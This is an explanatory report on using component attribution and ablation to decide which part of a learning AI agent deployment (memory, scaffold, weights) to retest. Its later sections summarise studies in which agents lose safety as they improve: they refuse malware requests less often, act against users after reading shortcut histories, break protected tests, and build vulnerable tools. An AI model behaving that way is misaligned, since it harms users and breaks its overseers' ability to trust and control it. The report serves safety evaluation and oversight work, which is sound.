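# Using component attribution to decide which part of a learning AI deployment to retest

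## The parts of a learning deployment and the retesting decision

Component attribution means estimating how much each part of an AI system contributed to a measured change in that system. It is mainly used for AI agents that keep changing after release. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. It may store notes from past jobs, run inside software that its developer replaces every few days, and receive new model weights, the numbers set during training. Any of these changes can make the agent more capable, in which case earlier tests no longer describe the system in use. An attribution estimate is one piece of evidence for deciding what to retest.

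Suppose a company assesses a coding agent in April. One test measures a dangerous capability, breaking into computer systems, through capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking tasks where the agent must find a hidden string. The agent solves 12 of 40, which is below the level at which the company would restrict access, so the company releases it to 200 customers. By November, one customer's copy has accumulated seven months of notes, and the company has updated the weights and replaced the software around the model many times. That copy now solves 20 of 40 on the same test, and the company has to decide what it must test again.

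A rise of that order takes little effort when someone is trying for it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hacking agent built on an open model a budget of eight hours on one H100 graphics processor. They raised its score on a capture-the-flag test by more than 40% relative to the baseline, without outside help, through repeated attempts, rewritten prompts and workflows, and further training on the agent's own successes. They were modelling a deliberate attacker, so the result shows what improvement is possible but gives little evidence of how quickly ordinary use would produce it.

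### The parts and who changes them

The agent in the example is a learning deployment, meaning an AI system in use whose memory, scaffold or weights keep changing as a result of its experience. The company runs 200 copies, called instances, each with its own memory, permissions and users. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, reserves the narrower term "self-evolving" for agents that update their own reusable state as they run. A learning deployment can also be a system that the developer retrains on records of its use.

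The base model is the trained language model, including any weight updates or adapters (small sets of extra weights that leave the original ones unchanged) added after release. The developer usually controls this part, and a new version reaches every instance that runs on it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor deploys a retrained version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use, turns users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts the weights and checks the result for regressions before deploying it. An operator can also limit a weight change to one customer by training an adapter on that customer's tasks and loading it only for them.

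The scaffold is the software around the model: prompts, skills, tools and control code. Many researchers call it a harness and count memory as part of it, but it is useful to treat memory separately because different people change the two at different speeds. In *Claude Code Release Pulse*, AR (2026) counted 385 versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between April 2025 and September 2026. Seventeen of those are old entries that the changelog lists under its first day, but the releases still fall on 258 separate days, or about every second day. That pace has since continued, with the changelog from Anthropic (2026) listing releases on seven dates between October 30 and November 10. Customers also change the scaffold through settings and standing instructions, and the agent can change it by writing its own extensions.

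A scaffold release may not reach all users at once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Two instances with the same product name can therefore be running different scaffolds at the same time.

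Memory is information that the system saves from past tasks and adds to the model's context (the text the model reads before it acts) on later tasks. The agent writes most of it, often several times a day. By default, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code keeps notes on corrections, preferences and ongoing work for each code repository. These notes stay on one machine, so they change only one instance. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that many agents can share, such as one that a whole organisation can read, used alongside private stores for each user. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and rewrites the stored memories, carrying lessons from one agent to others. The customer can approve each rewrite or let it take effect automatically,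 and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the customer also sets how often the process runs.

The type of part does not determine how widely a change spreads. Memory may be private or shared across a whole company, and a weight update may go to every customer or only one. To tell which instances a change affects, the company in the example needs a record of which version of each part each instance loads.

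### What an attribution result looks like

The basic tool is ablation, which means removing one part, or restoring its earlier version, and repeating the test with everything else held fixed. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, stresses the last condition. If the run without memory also has a shorter prompt or a smaller token budget, the difference in score reflects all of those changes together. For the coding agent, the natural comparison is with the assessed configuration, the exact combination of model, scaffold and memory on which the company ran its last full assessment. The company would restore the April memory under the November model and scaffold, rerun the 40 tasks, and then do the same for the scaffold and for the weights. This requires saved versions of all three parts. Companies usually have them for weights and code but often not for memory, though Anthropic's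 managed memory stores keep a log of changes and allow a return to an earlier version.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, ran an unusually clean experiment of this kind. They gave a small open model 109 tasks from four environments, among them a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. One version of the agent kept records of earlier successful attempts in its context, which is a simple form of memory. Another trained an adapter by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of its attempts. A third did both. The mean success rates were:

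| | Weights frozen | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 28.8% | 37.0% |
| **With memory** | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Memory alone added 20.6 percentage points and weight updates alone added 8.2. If the two gains were independent, both together would have added 28.8 points, but they added 22.8. The 6.0-point gap is an interaction effect, which is the difference between the joint change in score and the sum of the components' separate effects. Here it is negative, probably because the agent learned some of the same things through both channels. Interaction effects can also be positive, which is more worrying when the score measures a dangerous capability.

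Many published attributions are less complete. *SIA* (2026), which studies a system that improves its own scaffold and weights, tests scaffold changes alone and combined with weight updates, but not weight updates alone. On a legal classification test, it reports a score of 13.5% at the start, 50.0% after scaffold changes and 70.1% after weight updates as well, which gives the scaffold the larger share of the gain. On a task of speeding up numerical code, the weight updates have the larger share, because scaffold changes raised the score only from 0.105 to 0.120 and adding weight updates raised it to 1.475. An attribution applies only to the test that produced it. If the company found that memory explains the agent's progress on everyday programming, it still would not know what explains the agent's progress at hacking.

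Noise is the other common problem. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides the gains of four models on customer-service tasks between a memory-control layer and the content that the system learned. The learned content measurably helped one model, by 10.17 points. Every other estimate, including all four for the layer, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With under 90 tasks per model, a test like this could easily miss a real contribution of a few points, and a test with the company's 40 tasks would be even more likely to miss one.

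Ablation also works on unsafe behaviour. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran the same model on the same request with and without its memory. It attributed a violation to the memory only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had retrieved. This is a separate measurement from a component's share of a capability gain, so a company can't substitute one for the other.

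### Three scopes for a retest

With an attribution in hand, the company can draw the boundary of its retest in three places.

The company can retest only the changed part. If the ablations point to memory, it inspects the stored notes and reruns the tests in which the agent retrieves them. For everything else, it relies on carried-over results, which are earlier test results that it still trusts after a change without rerunning the tests. This option takes the least work, and a developer can automate much of it. *RADE* (2026) recommends running each update against a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set of unfamiliar ones, and counting how often the new version chooses a different kind of outcome, such as refusing a request that the old version answered. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so the comparison only identifies which requests a person should review.

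This scope leaves unchecked anything the chosen tests do not cover and any effect that depends on two parts at once. The prompt line in the Claude Code episode illustrates the first problem. It capped the length of the agent's messages, and Anthropic tested it for several weeks without seeing a regression. After release, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. That loss of coding quality put nobody in danger, but a narrow test can miss a gain in hacking skill in the same way. Mirtaheri and colleagues' results illustrate the second problem. On the database tasks, the agent with memory increasingly submitted its answer without first running a query to check it. When they added weight updates, much of the checking came back. Testing the memory alone would have revealed a habit that the combined system largely lacked.

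The dangerous form of such an effect is a compositional failure, which is unsafe behaviour that appears only when several changes, each safe alone, are active together. Checking for these failures pair by pair soon requires many tests. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) starts with updates that an agent made on only seven tasks, and combining them across 13 further tasks gives 182 combinations to examine.

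The company can instead retest the whole system, repeating the full assessment on the November combination of model, scaffold and memory. This tests the parts as they work together and produces a new assessed configuration to measure later changes against. It is also the slowest and most expensive choice, and it doesn't show which part caused the rise. The result covers only one instance, and another customer's instance has different notes and perhaps wider permissions. It also starts to go out of date with the next update.

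Another option is to retest other instances that share the changed part. If the new weights account for the rise from 12 to 20, all 200 customers may have the stronger agent, not only the one whose copy was tested. If the cause is a private memory on one machine, the other 199 are largely unaffected. The amount of testing grows with the number of instances, although the company can limit it by testing a sample. This leaves unchecked any instance outside the sample and, if the tests exercise only the shared part, how that part works with each customer's own memory and tools.

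The company can combine these options. It could run the full assessment on the instance with the high score, run a short hacking test on 20 others, and rely on carried-over results for the rest until those two sets of results come back. Choosing the combination when the attribution is unreliable is a separate problem.

### Why not retest everything every time

The machine time for one test is affordable. Wei and colleagues scored their agents on 36 held-out tasks from one of their hacking tests, with a default of 12 runs per task, or 432 runs in total. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that current agents cost $0.44 to $4.14 and take 6.7 to 17.7 minutes per task on ordinary coding work. If hacking tasks cost about the same and take about as long, 432 runs would cost roughly $190 to $1,800 and take 48 to 127 hours of agent time. Running them in parallel can reduce the wait to an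 afternoon.

A full assessment takes much more work than that, because it includes many tests and needs people to read the transcripts and draw out the agent's best performance. The 40% gain from eight hours of computing shows how far a quick run without such work can fall short of what the agent can do. If the full assessment took two weeks, the scaffold would go through about seven days of releases at Claude Code's pace before the assessors finished, and a model on Cursor's five-hour cycle could have had more than 60 updates. The assessors would then be approving a version that was no longer in use. Jarmak describes the same problem in large software organisations, where the complete build and test process is too slow to run on every change. Cursor runs a quick regression check before each deployment, and any system that changes daily ends up with some version of this. Full assessments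 have to be occasional, so something has to trigger them.

Testing too much wastes money and the time of scarce specialists, and it delays updates. In AR's count, at least 56% of the entries in Claude Code's changelog since February 2026 are fixes, so holding back releases leaves known faults in place. But these drawbacks are limited, and the company can end them at any time by testing less.

Under-testing means retesting too little, so that a new capability or unsafe behaviour goes unnoticed. If the agent has become better at breaking into computer systems, for example, the company keeps offering it with access rules and monitoring chosen for a weaker agent. A later test cannot undo a break-in that follows. Cleaning up the agent is also difficult. Chen and colleagues point out that a single working route is enough to establish an attack, while a repair has to deal with every place where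 the stored cause could become active again.

Suppose, for illustration, that a full retest costs $50,000 and that missing the capability would cause $20 million of damage on average. The full retest is then worth running if there is more than a 0.25% chance that it catches something the narrower test would miss. An attribution result can justify the narrower test only by bringing that chance below 0.25%, which would be hard with 40 tasks and three changing parts. For a property such as code style, a miss would do so little damage that the full retest would not be worth its cost.

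The possible damage also depends on where the change was made. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend stronger safeguards for updates with greater scope, persistence and potential to spread. On that principle, the new weights, which all 200 customers run, need much stronger evidence than a note in one customer's repository, unless that customer has given its agent access to something important.

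## Reading an attribution result before acting on it

The measured contribution of a part depends on the rest of the system at the time. New memory may add little to the agent a company assessed in April but account for much of what the November agent can do, because the November scaffold makes better use of it. Both measurements would be correct, but a company that has only one, and doesn't know which agent it came from, can easily retest the wrong parts.

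### Adding, removing and sharing out

In another invented example, an agent's memory, scaffold and model have all changed since its last full assessment. The company has kept the old and new versions of each, so it can build all eight combinations and run the same test on them. The three digits in each code below stand for memory, scaffold and model, in that order, with 0 for the assessed version and 1 for the current one. J110, for example, is the success rate with the new memory, the new scaffold and the old model. For now, the rates are assumed to be exact.

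| Combination | Code | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed configuration | J000 | 20% |
| New memory only | J100 | 26% |
| New scaffold only | J010 | 28% |
| New model only | J001 | 24% |
| New memory and scaffold | J110 | 46% |
| New memory and model | J101 | 30% |
| New scaffold and model | J011 | 32% |
| All three new | J111 | 50% |

The effect of adding a part is the change in score when the company puts that part's new version into the assessed configuration and leaves everything else old. The new memory adds J100 − J000 = 26 − 20 = 6 points, the new scaffold adds 8, and the new model adds 4. The company needs to know this effect when an update is about to reach an instance that otherwise still matches the assessed configuration, for instance because a customer has pinned the old versions of everything else.

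The effect of removing a part is the fall in score when the company restores the old version of that part in the current system. For memory, that is J111 − J011, or 50 − 32 = 18 points. Removing the scaffold lowers the score by 20 points, and removing the model lowers it by 4. This is the number to check before undoing a change, because subtracting it from the current score gives the score the company would be left with.

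The score rose by 30 points in all. The adding effects sum to only 18, and the removing effects sum to 42. The mismatch comes from memory and scaffold, which do more together than apart, and the interaction contrast measures by how much:

J11 − J10 − J01 + J00

Here the two digits stand for the two parts being compared, and the third part stays fixed. For memory and scaffold, the contrast is 46 − 26 − 28 + 20 = 12 points with the old model and 50 − 30 − 32 + 24 = 12 points with the new one. A contrast of zero means that each part has the same effect whether or not the other has changed. The contrast is zero for memory and model, and for scaffold and model. The company uses this contrast to decide whether it can test two changes separately.

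The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the whole gain into shares. Imagine the company upgrading one part at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and noting how much the score rises at the moment the new memory goes in. The Shapley value of memory is the average of those six rises. Memory goes in first in two of the orders and last in two others, so the average works out as:

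(J100 − J000)/3 + (J110 − J010)/6 + (J101 − J001)/6 + (J111 − J011)/3

With the numbers above, that is 2 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 12 points. The same calculation gives 14 for the scaffold and 4 for the model.

| | Adding | Removing | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Scaffold | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Model | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 18 | 42 | 30 |

Shapley values always sum to the total gain, which makes them convenient for a report and for deciding which part to investigate first, but they are a poor basis for setting the scope of a retest. In this example, the calculation evenly splits the 12 points that memory and scaffold produce jointly, so the shares don't show that the two depend on each other. Each share is also an average over six upgrade orders, and no instance runs that average, so a share of 12 does not predict what any actual change would do.

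For this agent, the model's effect is separable because the new model raises the score by 4 points with either memory and either scaffold. The company can therefore measure that effect in any of those combinations. It has to test memory and scaffold together, because testing the new memory only on the assessed scaffold would have shown a gain of 6 points, a third of what the memory contributes to the system now in use.

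"Separable" here means separable in percentage points on one test. The new model multiplies the score by 1.2 when memory and scaffold are both old but by less than 1.1 when both are new, so the effects interact when measured as ratios. Percentage points are the sensible scale if the company restricts access when the success rate passes a fixed level.

Some of the eight combinations may also be impossible to build. An old scaffold may be unable to read notes in a new format, and an adapter works only with the base weights it was trained on. When a combination won't run, the company can't calculate the contrast and should treat the two incompatible parts as one.

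### How much the numbers can bear

Measured success rates are estimates. Suppose the company makes 200 independent runs of each combination. The variance of an estimated rate p is then p(1 − p)/200, and the variance of the interaction contrast is the sum of the variances of the four rates it combines. For memory and scaffold with the old model, the standard error is the square root of (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.26 × 0.74 + 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.80)/200, or about 6.3 points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.4 to 24.4 points.

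So with 800 runs, the interval still includes zero. The same data fit an interaction of 24 points just as well, so they can't rule one out. Jarmak advises giving no verdict when a design is too coarse to detect the difference that matters for the decision. In that case, the company keeps the two parts together for the retest until it has better evidence, and how strictly it does this depends on how much harm a wrong attribution would do.

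Running all eight combinations gives the company two estimates of the same interaction, one with the old model and one with the new. The interval for their average runs from about 3 to 21 points, which excludes zero.

Showing that two parts do not interact is much harder. In the table, the interaction between memory and model is exactly zero, but 200 runs per combination would leave an interval of about 9 points on either side, even after averaging over both scaffolds. Narrowing that to 3 points takes around 1,800 runs per combination, or more than 14,000 in total. At the $0.44 to $4.14 per coding task given earlier, those runs would cost roughly $6,000 to $59,000, compared with $50,000 for the full retest in the earlier illustration. Showing that a narrow retest is justified can therefore cost as much as the full retest it was meant to avoid. This matters less where an interaction of 5 or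 10 points would do no harm.

Testing every combination on the same tasks narrows an interval with the least extra effort. The company can then subtract scores task by task, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard tasks. Matching worked well in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, who ran every version of the agent through the same five task orders. Memory and weight updates together gained 6.0 points less than the sum of their separate gains. Calculating this interaction separately for each order from their published scores gives −9.1, −5.4, −4.6, −4.4 and −6.2 points. The 95% interval for the mean is about −8.3 to −3.6, so the interaction is unlikely to be an accident of the task order. The interval applies only to those 109 tasks and to the memory rule that performed best, which the researchers picked after seeing the results.

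Calculating an interval requires repeated runs. In one of Jarmak's comparisons, one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run, and a 0.300 lead on one task contributed heavily to that result. After three runs of each, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

### Parts that need each other and parts that overlap

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, describe an agent that stores facts from past tasks and also writes skills, which are general procedures. In the terms used here, the facts are memory and the skills belong to the scaffold. After each task, the system makes the facts and skills that it has just used easier or harder to retrieve, depending on whether the task succeeded. Xu and Wang call this adjustment "return". They switched it on and off separately for facts and for skills, over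 600 simulated household tasks, with the model's weights frozen:

| | Skill return off | Skill return on |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact return off** | 59.67% | 57.17% |
| **Fact return on** | 60.33% | 63.17% |

Disabling fact return in the full system lowered success by 6.00 points, disabling skill return lowered it by 2.83, and disabling both lowered it by 3.50. Skill return raised success by 2.83 points when fact return was on but lowered it by 2.50 when fact return was off, an interaction of +5.33 points.

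A partial rollback has the lowest of the four scores. If the test had measured how reliably an agent refuses dangerous requests, a company that cautiously undid one change and kept the other would have ended up with the least safe of the four versions. Undoing one part of a joint change produces a separate configuration that the company needs to test like any other.

The exact size of this interaction is doubtful, and Xu and Wang report it without an interval. When they ran the full system in four other task orders, its success rate had a standard deviation of 2.96 points. If all four scores in the table varied that much independently, the estimate of the interaction would have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, which is larger than the interaction. Running all four versions in the same order probably cancels some of that variation. The experiment is better evidence that removing components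 one at a time can mislead than it is that the true interaction is near 5 points.

Parts can also overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, tested all eight combinations of three tools. The agent had to translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. It could compile its draft and read the error messages, search for definitions in Lean's library, and ask a smaller specialist model for a translation. The researchers counted a translation as a success if it compiled and a language model judged it faithful to the original. These are the success rates:

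| | No compiler feedback | Compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **No other tool** | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| **Translator** | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| **Search** | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| **Translator and search** | 36.00% | 60.50% |

Each kind of effect follows from these eight numbers by the same arithmetic as in the invented example:

| | Adding | Removing | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback | 41.50 | 24.50 | 32.5 |
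| Search | 13.25 | 1.75 | 7.0 |
| Translator | 4.75 | −1.50 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 59.50 | 24.75 | 40.75 |

Search adds 13 points when the agent has no other tools, but less than 2 points when it already has compiler feedback and the translator. The interaction between search and compiler feedback, averaged over configurations with and without the translator, is −11.1 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two tools provide overlapping information, since both query the same installed library and an agent without search can learn much about names and types from error messages. The translator helps slightly when the agent has no compiler feedback and hurts slightly when it does.

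Overlap can mislead a company that relies on removing parts to see what they contribute. Suppose the new memory and the new scaffold are each enough to give an agent some hacking skill. Restoring only the old memory or only the old scaffold leaves the score unchanged, so a company that tried each in turn could conclude that neither contributed to the skill. The sums of the removal effects in the tables give a quick check. The sum is much less than the total gain when parts overlap, as it is here (24.75 of 40.75 points), and more than the total when parts reinforce each other, as in the invented example. A sum close to the total is only partly reassuring, because overlap between one pair of parts can cancel out reinforcement between another.

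The Lean experiment is well designed on the points that usually go wrong. The agent's role and general instructions were the same in every version, and only the block describing the available tools changed. The version with no tools is an exception, because the researchers scored it from a single request to the model instead of running the agent's usual loop of steps. They reasoned that a loop without tools amounts to the same thing. If the loop itself helps, the adding effects include that help too.

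The reported interval for each tool's average effect across the settings of the other two is 28.7 to 35.9 points for compiler feedback, 3.6 to 10.0 for search and −2.1 to 4.0 for the translator. These averages don't show the large differences between subjects. Compiler feedback raised success by 53 points in complex analysis and by 19 in topology.

An overall figure can also hide interactions when one part has a much larger effect than the others. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) divided a scaffold into five parts and ran all 32 combinations with a small open model on questions that require combining several facts. A formula that added up a fixed effect for each part explained 91.6% of the variation between combinations. Liu concludes that developers can assess each part independently, but this is too strong for retesting. Most of the variation came from one part, tool use, which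 also contained the instructions for submitting an answer. The average score was 0.204 with tool use and 0.043 without it, so any formula that captures this difference will explain most of the variation, even if it misses interactions between parts.

Among the combinations that included tool use, the same part could help or harm, depending on which other parts were present. In Liu's tests, adding instructions for structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding them to tool use, planning and self-checking raised it by 0.094. These are single runs, and none of the largest reversals is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so any one of them may be noise. Even so, a good overall fit is weak evidence about a particular pair of parts. The pattern also changed with the task and the model. For example, self-checking hurt the small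 model but helped a larger one.

Each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so five parts need 32. *AgentSHAP* (2025) avoids running every combination by using random sampling to estimate Shapley values for an agent's individual tools, and it reports a consistency of 0.945 between repeated estimates. These values still divide the effects of interactions among the tools instead of showing them separately. For choosing the scope of a retest, it is usually better to treat the whole scaffold as one part, run the eight combinations, and split the scaffold further only if it turns out to matter.

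### What a removal takes away

The company can compare an agent with and without a part in two ways. It can train two copies from the same starting point, one with the part and one without, or it can remove the part from a finished agent. The results may differ because the parts of a finished agent have shaped each other. For example, the agent's notes record what it did with the weights it had at the time.

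In the main experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, each copy learns separately. They compared 14 ways of learning, built from four rules for what to keep in memory and two methods of updating weights, used alone and in combination. The effect of weight updates depended on both the update method and the memory rule. Reinforcement learning added 8.2 points without memory and between 1.1 and 6.3 points on top of memory, depending on the rule. The other method trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen extra feedback. It lowered the average score under two of the four memory rules. An attribution to "weight updates" therefore applies to one training method combined with one kind of memory.

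A further test removed either the memory or the adapter that held the weight updates from finished agents that had learned through both. This is closer to the position of a company with an agent already in use. On SWE-bench, where the agent repairs faults in a real code repository, one complete agent solved 43.8% of attempts. Removing the memory lowered this to 32.1%, and removing the adapter lowered it to 23.6%. On AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated phone and computer applications, the memory alone kept most of the complete agent's performance, while the adapter alone did worse than the original model with no learning.

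The SWE-bench result reverses the ranking from the main experiment. When separate copies learned under the same memory rule, the success rates were 35.6% with memory only, 21.8% with weight updates only and 39.9% with both. By that comparison, going without memory lowers the success rate by 18.1 points, and going without weight updates lowers it by 4.3.

The most likely reason is that the researchers tested the finished agents on tasks they had already seen. The main experiment avoided this, but the later test reused the same 22 tasks, all of which the adapter had trained on. The memory held records from far fewer of them, because under this rule it stopped accepting new records once it was full, which happened by the fifth task. So the adapter had many more chances to memorise solutions. Mirtaheri and colleagues warn that these figures can reflect memorisation. They also tested only one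 finished agent per memory rule and environment.

Companies can easily repeat this problem. If an agent worked through the 40 hacking exercises in an earlier assessment, and that session left notes behind or entered the training data, a rerun will attribute success to whichever part stored that information. The company needs fresh tasks for at least part of the comparison, and it should block test sessions from writing to memory. Memory can also have a different effect on tasks other than the ones that produced it. Notes from each of the other three environments raised success on SWE-bench and lowered it on AppWorld.

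Removing a component can also take away more than the company intended. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by querying a database. One of its tools translated structured requests into database queries, and those queries were the only place where the agent could see the real table and column names. Removing the tool from an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered its success on one set of databases by 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the tool appeared to matter little.

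The researchers then replaced the tool with a simple lookup that showed the same names but translated nothing. The agent scored 24.9 points higher with the lookup than with no tool at all, and 18.3 points higher than with the original tool. Seeing the names helped a lot and the translation did harm, but the ordinary ablation had measured only their combined effect. The measured dependence on the tool also varied with how easily the agent could do without it. On another set of databases, the agent without the tool succeeded 76.8% of the time when table names were readable enough to guess, and 22.2% of the time after the researchers replaced them with meaningless codes.

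Memory can combine functions in the same way. An agent's notes may contain lessons about how to break into a system and ordinary facts such as file locations, and restoring the April notes removes both. If the score then hardly changes, the company still doesn't know whether the lessons matter. Based on Khoeurn and colleagues' method, the company could add one more version, in which the agent gets the file locations but none of the lessons.

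### A checklist for an attribution result

Before using an attribution to narrow a retest, the company should be able to fill in five entries. If it can't, it should treat the attribution as a suggestion about where to look first and keep the retest's original scope.

1. The comparison point. Write down whether the figure comes from adding the part to the assessed configuration, removing it from the current one, or averaging over several combinations. Name the exact versions of the other parts, and record whether the two agents learned separately or someone stripped the part from a finished agent.

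2. The conditions that stayed fixed. These include the prompts, tool permissions, time and token limits, the version of the grading program and the starting state of each task. Jarmak once threw out a planned comparison because one version of the agent would have received an altered copy of the code repository under the same task name.

3. The interval. Give it for the effect that supports the decision, with the number of tasks and the number of runs per task shown separately, since five runs on 40 tasks say less about other tasks than one run on 200. Decide before the test how large an effect would change the scope.

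4. The interactions tested. List each pair of parts that the company proposes to test separately, with the contrast and its interval. An empty entry means that nobody has checked, and the pair stays together.

5. The tasks covered. State which capability or behaviour the test measured, and whether the agent could have met the tasks before. For memory, Jarmak recommends a separate result for the tasks on which the agent had something relevant to retrieve, because an average over all tasks can make useful notes look worthless if most of the tasks never call for them.

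## Why the source of a gain may not be the source of a new risk

Suppose ablations show that memory produced most of the coding agent's gain since April and that the new weights added almost nothing. The new weights may still need safety testing, because the ablations measured only how many tasks the agent solves. Each part has a separate effect on whether the agent refuses a dangerous request or stays within its permissions.

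Let R be the share of dangerous requests that the agent refuses, labeled with the same three-digit codes as the success rate J. The effect of removing the new weights is J111 − J110 for success and R111 − R110 for refusals. The first number can be zero while the second is minus 30 points, and measuring J more precisely would not reveal the difference in refusals.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests, using a simple scaffold called mini-swe-agent and three alternatives. No alternative raised any model's success rate, so a capability attribution would give the new scaffold no credit. Yet GLM-5.3-Flash broke protected tests in 36% to 62% of chains under the alternatives, compared with 26% under mini-swe-agent. With 58 chains, the smallest of those differences could be due to chance, but the largest is too big for that. The other models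 did not show this increase, so a company could not have predicted it from the scaffold alone.

### Misevolution through model, memory, tools and workflow

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether each part of an agent can make the agent less safe as it improves itself. They call this "misevolution" and divide it into four pathways: model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps in which the agent calls the model). In this report, tools and workflow are both part of the scaffold.

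Three of the pathways share a test, RedCode-Gen, which asks for 160 pieces of malware. In each case the agent had been improving at ordinary coding:

| Pathway | Model | What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Weights, through self-training | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Stored strategies from past tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% |
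| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Sequence of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The self-trained model had learned by inventing coding problems and solving them. A 14-billion-parameter version fell from 32.5% to 5.0%. The decline looked much smaller on HarmBench, a set of 400 varied harmful requests, where the share of safe answers from these two models and two related ones fell by only 4.5 to 7.8 points. A second experiment used an agent that operates a computer and had trained on tasks chosen to address its own failures. Its overall rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block programs. The 140 test cases covered ten scenarios, so the figures for individual scenarios are rough. Even so, an overall safety score can worsen while the results for some scenarios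 improve.

To test memory, Shao and colleagues had the agent do three rounds of work on 50 software repair problems and summarise the strategies that had helped. They then put those strategies in its context and asked it for malware. It refused less often and produced successful malicious code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. In a separate test, they wrote 40 short histories in which shortcuts had earned good ratings, such as a customer-service agent giving refunds. After reading these histories, seven models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, so the result measures how susceptible the models are. Such histories might be rare in ordinary use.

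The workflow experiment started with a single step that wrote an answer. An automatic search then tried 20 revisions and kept the one that scored best on a coding test. That revision made three independent attempts and selected among them. Although this design looks harmless, its selection step favoured detailed answers, so when the request was for malware, it chose working malicious code over a version that only printed messages. The selection step caused both the higher coding score and the harmful output, so attributing the gain would have identified the right part to retest.

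The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task the agent could build a tool, for example one that unpacks archive files, and in the second it was given a similar job that contained a security trap. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In slightly more than half of those failures, the tool was vulnerable. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, so a company that inspected only the new tool would have missed these failures. In another test, six models were given popular software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. The best model declined to turn the projects into tools only 7.28% of the time.

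These experiments changed one part at a time, in different agents and with different models. They show that any part can reduce safety, but not how much each part contributes to a single agent's loss of safety. One attempted fix, an added instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, comes closer to showing this. It raised malware refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% without changing the stored strategies, so some of the harm from the memory depended on the prompt.

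Newer models have the same weaknesses in different components. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in the memory test, but it behaved unsafely in 40% of the tasks that reused a tool and accepted 86% of the malicious projects. Its memory result would have been a poor reason to skip the tool tests. Both of the tool failure rates were zero for every model before the agents could extend their own toolsets.

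Self-modification can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own standing instructions. They then gave one agent's revised instructions to four models and tested the models with 30 attacks hidden in web pages. Between one and six fewer attacks succeeded on each model. Much of the discussion on Moltbook was about security, which may explain the improvement. Whether an agent becomes safer or less safe therefore depends on what it has learned, which a capability score does not measure.

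### Harmless experience that makes an agent less safe

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose entire experience came from harmless tasks. A company might not expect trouble from such agents. The researchers kept the weights of seven models fixed and gave each a memory of past work, either browsing websites or doing simulated household chores. They then measured the attack success rate, which is how often the agent carried out harmful requests.

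In one set of experiments, the researchers built the memory in advance and froze it. The attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models on three safety tests. On BrowserART, which contains 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a larger web test, the increases were between 1.8 and 6.7 points. The smallest of these could be noise on its own, but noise could not explain an increase in every comparison. When the agents instead added to their memory as they worked, the rate rose early and stayed up. For one model, it did not return to its starting level over more than 800 harmless tasks.

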